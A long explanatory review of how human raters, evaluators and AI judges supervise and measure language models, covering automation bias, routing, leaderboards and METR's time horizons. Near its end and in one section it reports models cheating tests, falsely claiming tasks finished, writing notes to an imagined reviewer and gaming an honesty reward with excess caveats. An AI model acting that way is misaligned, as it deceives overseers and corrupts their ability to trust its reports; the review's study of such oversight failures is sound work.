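Some human corrections were clearly relevant to safety. Among household tasks with well-specified objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. In reports by a simulated share trader, Sonnet wrongly labelled as deceptive 31 honest messages that people judged correctly, and people made the reverse error only twice.

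Other corrections may be due more to the test's format. Questions about culture, which make up almost a third of the items, asked raters to mark each proposed answer true or false, and 93% of these questions had exactly one true answer. When Sonnet marked several answers as true, people were right in 96 disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When Sonnet marked only one, it was right in 133 and people in 20. People may have assumed that a quiz question has one right answer, and telling the model this in its instructions might have removed much of their advantage.

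The 78.0% also includes luck. If two sources guess independently at a yes-or-no question that neither can answer, each will be right half the time, but an ideal selector will be right 75% of the time because it picks the correct guess whenever there is one. No real selector could recover that part of the gain, because it wouldn't have the answer in advance.

The researchers also chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected several others because models were already nearly perfect at them. On one rejected test, finding hidden backdoors in code, the model scored 95.8%. The 12.7% opportunity therefore applies to tasks that are still difficult for models, and would be smaller for an ordinary mix of work.

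### Help made people repeat the AI's errors

For the candidate answers, Sonnet proposed up to three, each with a short reason. The researchers showed them in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence so that raters would not simply defer to its highest-confidence answer. For the subtasks, Gemini divided each question into steps and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters could edit those answers and completed the rest themselves.

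| | All items | Items the model got wrong | Items the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | 76% → 84% |
| Subtasks (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | 78% → 89% |

The first column of the table shows that candidate answers made little difference to people's accuracy and that subtasks raised it slightly. But of Sonnet's 347 errors per 1,000 items, people corrected 127 without help and only about 71 with candidate answers. This lowers the highest accuracy possible from always choosing correctly between the person's answer and the model's, from 78.0% to about 72.4%. With candidate answers, people became more accurate on items the model already got right, which doesn't help a system that can use the model's answer.

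Hiding the ranking did not prevent this. When Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong but another of its candidates was right, only 11% of raters who chose a listed candidate picked the right one on the deception dataset, and 16% on the preference dataset. They would have done better by ignoring the reasons and picking at random.

One item shows how a plausible reason can change a correct judgement. A trading agent bought shares after receiving inside tips, then told its manager that the tips had played a part in the decision. The reference label was "not deceptive", and all three unassisted raters agreed. Sonnet offered two candidate answers with reasons. One was "deceptive", because the message tried to obscure the basis for the trade, and the other was "not deceptive", because the message disclosed part of that basis. All three raters who saw these candidates chose "deceptive", although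 they were less confident than the unassisted raters.

Subtasks also caused other problems. On the questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left no blanks in 86.5% of sessions, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. In one factual item, raters had to find a Danish film director from the birth years of two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the raters saw only its intermediate steps. Each rater relied on a different pre-filled fact and named a different wrong director.

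These comparisons are observational. The researchers ran each condition as a separate study on Prolific, and it is unclear from their records whether people were assigned to conditions at random. Sonnet supplied all the candidate answers and Gemini all the subtasks, so the effect of the method cannot be separated from that of the model. The assistants could not search the web, whereas the models tested on their own could for the factual and cultural questions. The lack of web search may explain much of the 26-point fall in accuracy on one factual dataset when people had candidate answers.

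Still, the assisted groups did better on items where the model was right and worse on items where it was wrong, as expected from automation bias. A less able group of raters would probably have done worse on both.

Shi and colleagues built on two other studies from 2026 that suggest a better form of help. In *Human-AI Complementarity: A Goal for Amplified Oversight*, Jain and colleagues found that raters checking facts relied too heavily on the AI when they saw its verdict, but more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Yuzheng Xu and colleagues tested nine tasks. Splitting the work into subtasks helped people with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely for detecting deception, because people answered questions about the topic of a conversation and nobody had the job of judging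 whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

Developers can also record the rater's own answer before showing any advice, as they might before letting raters confer. Shi and colleagues recommend using items where the model is confidently wrong to test both this approach and showing raters evidence without verdicts.

### Choosing between the two answers

A developer can also leave people unassisted and choose between their answer and the AI's afterwards. Researchers call this routing. The simplest rule takes whichever answer was given with more confidence. Another uses the human answer whenever the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. A third uses a statistical model, fitted to items with known answers, to predict which answer is right.

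Exactly one source is right on 282 of the 1,000 items in the table, and always choosing Sonnet gets 155 of these right, or 55%. A router is therefore useful only if it picks the right source on more than 55% of these items. At 70%, it would raise total accuracy from 65.3% to about 69.5%.

Shi and colleagues tested routing on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, routing was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better single source. With all test items pooled, Sonnet alone was 67.0% accurate and the ideal selector 79.1%. The best rule for routing between Sonnet and unassisted people reached 68.0%, capturing about a twelfth of the possible gain.

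The rules failed mainly because confidence was a poor guide to correctness. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right answer has the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is 68% for Gemini, and 64% for the human raters when their agreement is used as the measure of confidence. Rescaling the scores so that "80% sure" means right 80% of the time does not solve this, because it barely changes how the answers rank by confidence.

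Confidence is least useful when a model makes the same mistake every time. The researchers asked each model every question five times and used the agreement among its answers as one measure of confidence. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that people had judged correctly, and the rule for choosing between the model's answer and people's kept Sonnet's in all 39. One fitted rule never chose people's answers over Gemini's, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

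Another router used only the question and general rules about what people do better. It found many corrections that the confidence rule missed, but also replaced more correct AI answers with wrong human ones. On the safety and deception datasets, both approaches missed the same 59% or so of human corrections, compared with 3–4% on the other datasets.

Jain and colleagues found that using the AI's confidence to decide whether a person or the AI should check a fact worked better than relying on either alone. A developer with one stable task and plenty of known answers may therefore find a routing rule that works. The results of Shi and colleagues give reason to doubt that one rule will work across tasks.

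### Sending people only the hard items

Routing saves no human work if people have already answered everything. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, proposed a way to decide which preference pairs people need to see at all:

1. A language model labels every pair.
2. Engineers train a reward model on those labels.
3. For each pair, software subtracts the reward of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one. A large positive gap means that the label fits the general pattern. A negative gap means that the reward model contradicts a label it was trained on.
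4. Software reverses the labels with the most negative gaps, and people label the next most doubtful pairs.
5. Engineers retrain the reward model on the human labels, which they count several times over, and on the AI labels that fit the pattern best. They then repeat the process from step 3.

The researchers tested the method on the Anthropic dataset that SEAL examined and on summaries of Reddit posts. With human labels for 6% of the Anthropic pairs, accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With human labels for 7% of the summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Each of these human labels improved accuracy more than a label for a randomly chosen pair did, by a factor of about 16 on the Anthropic dataset and five on the summaries.

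Language models trained on the resulting labels also did slightly better than models trained entirely on human labels. On the Anthropic data, they beat the starting model in 58.1% of comparisons, against 55.7% for the models trained on human labels, though another language model judged these comparisons. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing noisy labels.

The human labels in this experiment appear to have been the ones already in the datasets. If so, no rater had to label only doubtful pairs. That would be harder than labelling an ordinary mixture, and if each pair took three times as long, 6% of the labels would take about 18% of the time. Some pairs would also be doubtful because people want different things, so a single label for them could be arbitrary.

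RLTHF also cannot find errors that the language model makes consistently. If the language model always prefers the longer answer, the reward model will learn the same preference, and those pairs will have large positive gaps. People would see almost none of them, because RLTHF has people check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs in that region. The routers failed for the same reason when Sonnet was unanimously wrong. A developer who uses either method should therefore also have people check a random sample of the items on which the AI seems certain.

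### Do AI feedback and automatic checks make raters obsolete?

Many developers would rather not send most items to human raters. AI labels are cheap and immediate, and developers can use a written list of principles to specify what the model should value. For mathematics and programming, software can check answers without a human or AI judge. If AI models already match or beat hired raters, keeping the raters may only add noise and delay.

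Developers' own documents show that automated feedback has already replaced much of the work of human raters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training on mathematics and code with fixed rules that check the final answer or run the program. The developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because the language model being trained might find ways to exploit them. They did use one to reward general helpfulness, but trained it on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. That model judged each pair four times with the order of the answers varied, which guards against a preference for whichever answer comes first.

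The *Kimi K2* report (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a model that compares its own outputs using rubrics, some of which human annotators wrote. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses the document to create training data, including rankings of possible answers. But Anthropic also engages workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025). None of these documents gives the share of judgements that people supplied.

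When people write principles and criteria instead of comparing answers, the wording matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues found that better definitions of errors and quality criteria raised an AI judge's precision by 11% and its recall by 6%. But the small model that pre-filled labels sometimes did worse when its instructions included a definition of the quality in question.

People also have to check the AI judge. At Meta, 17 researchers reviewed a judge's grades on four criteria for 397 answers to questions about images. They agreed with all four grades 79.55% of the time, and with the grades on a single criterion 83–92% of the time. But the researchers gave the top grade about 90% of the time, averaged over the four criteria. A judge that always gave the top grade would therefore have matched them about 90% of the time, while the real judge averaged 89%.

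The judge was meant to find poor answers, and this agreement rate is almost no evidence of whether it could. A useful check needs enough poor answers to measure how many the judge misses. Impressions can't replace such a check, since many of the researchers felt that the judge was too harsh, although it gave fewer low grades than they did. Calderon and colleagues proposed a more formal check, the alternative annotator test.

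Automatic checks also need people to decide what counts as passing. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own evaluations of their models on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. A reward based only on passing the tests would favour successful cheating over admitting failure.

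### What AI judges inherit

An AI judge does not get tired, but if it learned from raters' labels, it will tend to share their preference for long, confident answers. Models also have biases of their own. Researchers who tested GPT-4 as a judge in 2023 reported that it favored longer answers, answers in certain positions and possibly its own writing. Varying the order of the answers does not reduce the preference for length.

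AI judges from different developers can make similar errors, so combining them helps less than combining independent judges. If the errors of any two AI judges had a correlation of 0.60, as Sonnet's and Gemini's did, the formula for the effective number of raters implies that five judges would be worth roughly 1.5 independent ones, and no number of judges would be worth more than 1.7. This probably overstates how much the models share, because the correlation partly reflects items that are hard for everyone. But people's errors on the same items were less correlated with the models', so adding one human judgement can help more than adding another AI judgement, even if the person is less accurate.

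This advantage lasts only while people form their own views. If they adopt the AI's suggestions and engineers use the resulting labels to train the next AI judge, the new judge will learn the old one's mistakes from data marked as human.

### Raters who use chatbots without saying so

Raters can also use AI without the developer's knowledge. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked crowdworkers to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from the text and keystroke records that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. In a later study, members of the same group estimated that about 30% of workers did so when given no instructions about using models. Asking workers not to use a model and disabling copy and paste cut this by about half.

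Both studies are from the early days of ChatGPT and concern writing, which a chatbot speeds up far more than it speeds up choosing between two answers. They do not show how many preference raters use chatbots now. But a rater who is paid per task and must read two long technical answers has a clear reason to paste them into a chatbot.

Raters' use of AI harms the data more when they don't declare it, because the developer then counts the AI's answer as independent human evidence. Suppose three of five raters give a pair of responses to the same chatbot and copy its choice. That choice becomes the majority answer, and the Dawid-Skene method would give the three raters extra weight because they agree with each other.

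The problem may also affect the complementarity study. Only the instructions for the household tasks prohibited outside help, and Shi and colleagues do not know what participants used. If some "unassisted" raters consulted a chatbot, their errors would resemble the models' errors more closely, and the true opportunity could be larger than 12.7%.

Bans on chatbot use are hard to enforce when raters work at home. A developer can reduce the temptation by paying for the time that careful reading takes, and can offer an approved tool that records when raters use it. It can also include items that popular chatbots are known to get wrong. A rater who repeatedly makes the same mistakes as the chatbots may be copying, although some people will make them unaided.

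### Tasks on which people are reliably wrong

The case for keeping human raters depends on their judgement being useful. Bowkis and colleagues at AISI consider what happens when it isn't. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in a picture even though nobody can fully specify what makes a picture contain one. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed.

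Their main example is research on whether an advanced AI system is safe. Researchers cannot test a possibly dangerous system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests. Someone then has to judge how far each result applies to real use and how much the results prove together. Physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give it up. Safety researchers may not be able to correct a comparable mistake before someone deploys the system.

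More human feedback would not solve this, because training would remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave mostly those they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, such as giving a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. And they can produce more research than anyone can review carefully.

Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles to splitting the work into subtasks, which is the usual solution. Some subtasks still require the same kind of judgement, such as deciding how relevant an experiment is. Combining the answers is also difficult if they share a hidden assumption. Suppose ten checks each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If they failed independently, all ten would miss it about six times in a million. But if they all rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all fail when it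 is, the chance that all ten miss the flaw is at least 5%.

The argument is about automating safety research, so it applies only in part to someone comparing two chatbot replies. It also offers no experimental evidence and does not estimate how many tasks are of this kind. But it weakens the case for replacing raters as much as the case for relying on them, because people cannot confirm that an AI judge no longer has their flaws by checking whether they agree with it.

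Bowkis and colleagues suggest two other routes. One is to train models on related tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over, which requires a way to predict when it will. The other is to improve supervision, for example through debate. To test either, they propose using tasks that are easy for specialists to judge but hard for everyone else. Researchers could treat the specialists' answers as correct and measure whether a given form of help brings non-specialists' answers closer to them.

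## What goes wrong when people judge finished models?

The people who test a finished model can be as hurried, poorly paid and easily impressed by style as those who labelled its training data. Some vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Others do the same tasks as a model, so that researchers can compare the results. Still others use the model to do a task, and researchers measure how well they do.

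### Voting on a public leaderboard

The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Chatbot Arena. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes how it works. A visitor types any prompt, and the site shows answers from two randomly chosen models without naming them. The visitor votes for the better answer, and the site reveals the names and updates the ranking. Visitors have cast millions of votes.

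The ranking uses Elo scores, a scale from chess based on the same formula as a reward model's scores. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of comparisons with the lower-scoring model, and one with a 10-point lead should win 51.4%. It takes about 9,500 direct comparisons to distinguish a 10-point lead from a tie with the usual statistical confidence.

Voting has two advantages. Voters write their own prompts, so they know what they wanted, and a model is less likely to have seen these new prompts in training than the questions of a fixed test. But nobody screens or trains the voters, gives them a correct answer to compare with, or asks them to spend a set amount of time on the task. Someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer can't easily tell which of two confident replies is right, so raters' preference for length and formatting probably affects these votes too.

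Close rankings are also fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing three in every 100,000 votes can change which models come top. The removed votes are chosen because they affect the result most, so removing the same number at random would rarely have this effect. The researchers found similar fragility on leaderboards for images, web design, search and longer conversations.

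The same paper cites an experiment showing that a few hundred dishonest votes, among 1.7 million, could change the top of the ranking. Hiding the models' names gives limited protection because an attacker can often recognise a model from its answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the Arena looks for malicious users, blocks bots, limits the votes from each internet address and removes duplicate prompts. In early 2025 the Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

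Developers can gain an advantage without dishonest votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues reported that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on the Arena and published only the best result. They also found that the Arena showed proprietary models to voters more often than open ones and removed fewer of them, which gave the developers of proprietary models more data about what voters like.

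Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average, through luck alone. Fresh votes after release would remove that luck. If the versions do differ, though, the company is also selecting the one that pleases voters most, which may not be the most accurate, and fresh votes would not correct for that. Choosing a version this way is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models, with voters in place of the reward model.

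### Correcting the ranking for style

In August 2024 the Arena's operators published a way to adjust for style, in a post called *Does style matter?* The method adds a term to the formula behind the ranking:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + c × (difference in style)

Software estimates c and all the strengths together from the votes, and the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths. For example, if A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, its log-odds of winning are 0.41. If A's answers are longer and the extra length accounts for 0.30 of that, the remaining 0.11 means A would win about 53% of comparisons between answers of equal length.

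The adjustment covers only the features that someone has chosen to measure, and flattery and unearned confidence are harder to measure than length and formatting. It can also underrate a model. If the model's answers are longer because they include a necessary warning, the formula may treat part of the warning's value as an effect of length. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary the length while keeping the content fixed.

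Critics were still citing the findings of Singh and colleagues in October 2026. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes from them that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users with typical questions, and reveal little about long tasks with serious consequences. The point about long tasks is convincing, since a vote usually follows a short exchange. But treating votes as a measure of persuasiveness goes further than the evidence, because voters can also notice when an answer is wrong or useless. The audit by Singh and colleagues also dates from 2025, so it doesn't show how well the 2026 rules work.

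### The evaluator as a user

*ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should design a human evaluation as carefully as a company designs a product for its customers. The framework has six parts: consistency, scoring criteria, test sets that reveal differences between models, user experience, responsible AI and scalability. This position paper by Amazon researchers takes most of its evidence from earlier work in psychology and user experience.

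That earlier work shows that people tend to believe statements that are easy to read, so an accuracy rating may partly measure fluency. Elangovan and colleagues found that nine of 19 papers from leading medical journals used rating scales to judge whether a model's answers were correct and complete. Researchers who use such ratings could conclude that a chatbot is as accurate as a doctor when they have only shown that its answers are as easy to read. Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting an answer into separate facts, as DxHF does, and checking each one.

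Ratings are also unstable. In one study of recommendation systems, 65% of users changed a rating when they rated the same item again after a short interval. People are more consistent about very good and very bad items than about those in between. This is a problem when comparing two current models, because most of their answers will be decent and so will fall in the range where people rate least consistently.

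One remedy for inconsistent ratings, used in recommendation systems, is to ask the same person more than once, discard ratings that differ too much, and keep the most neutral of the rest. This makes sense for a film service, where a neutral rating does little harm. When comparing models, keeping the most neutral rating could hide a real difference, so a simple average of the repeated ratings would be safer.

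Elangovan and colleagues also recommend shuffling the order of the two answers for every item, so that anchoring on the first one doesn't always help the same model.

A more basic problem is that people may prefer a tool that serves them worse. In an early experiment on computer menus, participants preferred a two-level menu, though they worked faster and made fewer mistakes with a single-level one. Research on products also suggests that looks matter most at first use and much less later, and a leaderboard vote records a first impression. For a model that drafts emails, Elangovan and colleagues would measure how long people take to send a good email, as well as which draft they like.

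### How good is the human in a human baseline?

A human baseline is people's score or completion time on the tasks researchers give a model. Researchers use it to support claims such as "the model outperforms experts", which are only as reliable as the choice of people and the conditions they worked under.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. Under the standard, developers who use a human baseline should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard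 and found noticeable gaps.

The conditions under which people work can change what a human baseline measures. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* recruited 424 experienced fact checkers through Prolific and paid them £15 an hour. Participants spent about three minutes on each item, and the researchers excluded the four people who failed the three attention checks. But everyone could consult AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively, so the baseline is a poor estimate of what such people can do without AI, though it fairly reflects how they work now.

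Attention checks catch people who have stopped reading, but not those who read but make little effort. Paying for correct answers may help. In pilots for *ChatBench* (2025), a Microsoft study of people working with chatbots, average accuracy was higher with incentives in 19 of 27 combinations of mathematics test, model and way of answering. The improvement was small, and each pilot recruited participants separately, so differences between the groups may explain some of it. Still, a developer who pays people badly for a human baseline may make a model look better than it is.

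Even the number of participants can be unclear. *Think Fast* (2026) used timings from 733 attempts, 495 of them successful, by people from the researchers' professional networks. The 31 participation records came from two systems that identified participants differently, so the researchers could not tell how many individuals took part. If a few people supplied most of the timings, their habits would affect many tasks.

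### How METR times its tasks

The research organisation METR measures AI progress in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, that the model completes half the time. The chance of success follows

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. Every horizon therefore depends on the values of t.

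To measure how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. It recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and offered bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others. The original study used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours, or about 15 months of full-time work. For each task, METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five.

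Several of these choices affect the result, and they don't all push it in the same direction.

| Choice | Effect on the recorded task length |
|---|---|
| Count only successful attempts | Too short, especially for long tasks |
| Use the geometric mean | About a fifth shorter than with the ordinary average |
| Hire people who don't know the project | Much longer than for people who do |
| Estimate the time instead of measuring it | Wrong in either direction, but probably too long for the longest tasks |

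The pay scheme also encouraged people to give up. A contractor who was stuck could earn more by making a quick guess and moving to another task. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by someone who wrote one of the tasks, adds that METR mostly stopped people at eight hours. If most people would need twelve hours for a task but a few finish in seven, the recorded length will be seven hours.

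Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the contractors, using the same method as for the models. METR paid the contractors for up to eight hours per task, so their time horizon should have been around eight hours, but it was about 1.5. Kwa and colleagues blame this largely on how METR paid the contractors, and did not treat 1.5 hours as a measure of human ability. Anyone who did would have concluded that models were about to overtake professionals.

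Familiarity with the work made an even larger difference. On a handful of real problems from METR's software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A two-hour horizon therefore means roughly what a new freelancer could do in two hours, which an experienced employee might do in only a few minutes.

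Even the shorter times include more than the work of the task. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or figuring out how to submit an answer. A clearer screen would have shortened these times and so lowered the time horizon of any model that solved the tasks.

### What an estimated time does to the result

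When nobody has successfully completed a task, METR's researchers estimate how long it would take a person. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with measured human times fell from six to five, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

Errors in estimates of task length cause trouble when they differ between tasks. If every estimate were twice the true length, every horizon would double but the growth rate would stay the same. METR (March 2026) found that about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Single measured attempts are only somewhat better, with 80% within a factor of about three.

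When people estimate how long tasks take, the longest estimates tend to be too long, even if overestimates and underestimates are equally common. Suppose 100 tasks really take four hours and 20 take sixteen. In each group, half of the estimates are right, a quarter are four times too long and a quarter are four times too short. Researchers will then label 35 tasks as taking sixteen hours, of which 25 really take four. A model that solves those 25 will seem able to do sixteen-hour work.

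METR tried to estimate the size of this effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extending the trend backwards to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction reduced the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is shaky because it extrapolates beyond the data, and METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

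METR's main defence is that the long-run trend matters more than any single horizon. Its tasks range from about a second to more than 20 hours, so an error by a factor of two or three is small compared with the whole range. METR found that horizons have doubled every 131 days for models since 2023, and at that rate the correction for Opus 4.6 amounts to less than three months of progress.

That defence is weaker for recent changes in the trend. Older models fail nearly all the long tasks, so estimates for those tasks mostly affect the horizons of newer models. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with the point that a consistent error in the long estimates could have made progress appear to speed up more or less in 2025 than it really did.

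Timing the remaining 26 tasks would help, because the geometric mean of three times would usually be within a factor of two of a task's true length. But three successful attempts at each task would take at least 624 hours, and often fewer than half of the attempts at long tasks succeed. METR also considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than their timing, and the strongest models fail very few of the tasks. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

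### Testing people and models together

Neither a leaderboard nor a human baseline measures how well a person does with a model's help. Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in which members of the public used chatbots to make decisions about medical scenarios. The models did far better on their own than people did when using them.

A model tested alone receives the whole description of the case, whereas a user has to decide which symptoms to mention, understand the reply, and choose among the model's suggestions. A doctor would ask about the missing facts, but a chatbot that scores well on complete descriptions may not. A developer who reports only the model's own score therefore leaves out the steps where a patient is most likely to go wrong.

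ChatBench made a similar comparison with ordinary test questions. Participants answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot, either giving their own answer first or going straight to the conversation. In the second pilot, people changed 66 wrong answers to right ones after talking to the chatbot, and 63 of the new answers were ones the chatbot had given. Almost all the gains came from adopting the chatbot's answer, so they depended on the chatbot being right. Measuring the net benefit also requires counting the right answers that people abandoned.

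In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that safety tests should score the person and the AI system as a pair. The paper responds to LabSafety Bench, a test on which models did not exceed 70% accuracy at identifying laboratory hazards. Its creators concluded that the models were unsafe to deploy. Radpour replies that laboratory workers also miss hazards, and that an imperfect second check can still prevent accidents.

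If the worker finds 80% of hazards, the AI finds 70%, and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of hazards, compared with 20% for the worker alone. The AI's check prevents more misses when the worker is less reliable. For a tired worker who finds only half of the hazards, the same AI cuts the misses from 50% to 15%.

If their errors have a correlation of r, the share that both miss becomes

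0.06 + r × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.06 + 0.18r

The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41 in the complementarity study described earlier. At that value, the pair would miss about 13.5% of hazards, and half of the expected gain would disappear. Nobody has measured this correlation for laboratory hazards.

The AI can also change how carefully the worker looks. If the worker acts on every correct warning, the pair misses only the hazards that both miss. But a worker who assumes that no warning means no hazard may find fewer of those the AI missed than they would have found without it. If the worker finds fewer than a third of them, the pair misses more than the 20% of hazards the worker would have missed alone, and the AI is no longer useful.

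Radpour recognises this danger and wants tests to measure how far errors overlap and whether people act on warnings. But the paper's percentages are projections, and Radpour treats false alarms mostly as an inconvenience. People who receive many false warnings may start to ignore the true ones. A useful trial would record both false alarms and misses, and compare workers who have the AI with similar workers who don't.

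### Are such studies worth the cost?

Human studies are slow and expensive, and developers replace models quickly, so a user trial of one chatbot may be out of date before publication. Results are also hard to repeat. Elangovan and colleagues cite research which found that fewer than 5% of human evaluations in language research were repeatable.

The cost objection applies less to human baselines than to trials with users. Once METR has timed people on a task, it can reuse that time for every later model, and a new evaluation usually takes a week or two. A trial with users needs new participants for each model. Elangovan and colleagues suggest first using automatic tests to reduce the number of models, and choosing the test items that best distinguish between them. Developers could then save user trials for decisions in which people's behaviour matters, such as whether to offer a chatbot for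 medical advice.

Elangovan and colleagues see poor repeatability as a reason to design studies better. They blame much of it on vague instructions, overly complex tasks, unsuitable evaluators, small samples and rating scales. Even the question "Is there a dog in this image?" is ambiguous, since a toy dog or a wolf might count. One remedy they describe is to have some workers look for ambiguous items, label a few as examples, and add them to the instructions before the main work begins.

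Better evaluators can sometimes grade faster as well as more consistently. When METR had people grade solutions to problems from its own software, contractors took eight minutes per solution on average, and their scores had correlations of 50–60%. Maintainers took three and a half minutes, and their scores had correlations of 88–91%. However, there were only a few problems, and the maintainers knew the code unusually well.

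## What mistakes do the people who build training runs and tests make?

Raters and evaluators depend on training code, tests and answer keys written by other people, who also work under deadlines with imperfect tools. Mistakes in this work can do more damage than a rater's, because a single wrong line of code can change the effect of every label in a training run, and every model that takes a test is misgraded if the answer key is wrong.

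### A reversed sign

Ziegler and colleagues trained models to continue a piece of text in a positive tone. When they refactored their code (reorganised it without intending to change what it does), they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model towards the texts that raters liked least.

A reversed reward would normally produce gibberish, which is easy to notice. The reward that training maximises includes the penalty for moving away from the original model, so reversing it encourages the model to abandon normal language. But the same bug also reversed the penalty itself. The two reversals cancelled out for the penalty, and the model went on writing natural English. In the notation used earlier, the ideal policy became

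new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(−β × score)

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" reports a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so training favored text that raters would score low. The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

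The error was probably a slip in Reason's sense, since nobody intended to reverse anything. Telling engineers to be careful does little to prevent slips. A short automatic check might have caught this one by running a few steps of training on two texts, one clearly better than the other, and confirming that the better one becomes more probable.

The run also had no alarm. Any rater who saw the outputs that night could have told that something was wrong, but could respond only with low ratings, which the reversed sign turned into rewards. Ziegler and colleagues suggested borrowing Toyota's Andon cord, which production-line workers pull to call for help and, if necessary, stop the line. A rater's version could be a button that pauses training until an engineer has checked the run. It would work only if an engineer were on call and raters lost no pay by pressing it.

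They also planned to stop collecting labels continuously. Labelling, reward-model training and reinforcement learning had all run at once, and a bug in any of them could break the whole run. They proposed collecting a batch of labels, training the reward model, freezing it and training the language model before collecting the next batch. This wouldn't have prevented the reversed sign, but it would have given someone a natural point to read the outputs.

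### Faults in later training runs

Developers rarely publish their training mistakes in detail. An exception is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which covers faults in reinforcement learning environments, the automatically scored tasks on which a model practises. A faulty environment may let the model earn the reward without doing the task, or may leave it no honest way to earn the reward.

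In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model had also learned to add too many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier saved version. It also found that several misconfigurations had caused some runs to train on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. While investigating, the company found other problems in code that had grown messy over time.

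Workload was a latent condition here. By spring, Anthropic's staff were producing environments faster than its systems could check them, and a person had to make a decision on each one the software flagged. In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. The company flagged over 10% of the environments in use and allowed them back into use only after someone had fixed them. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

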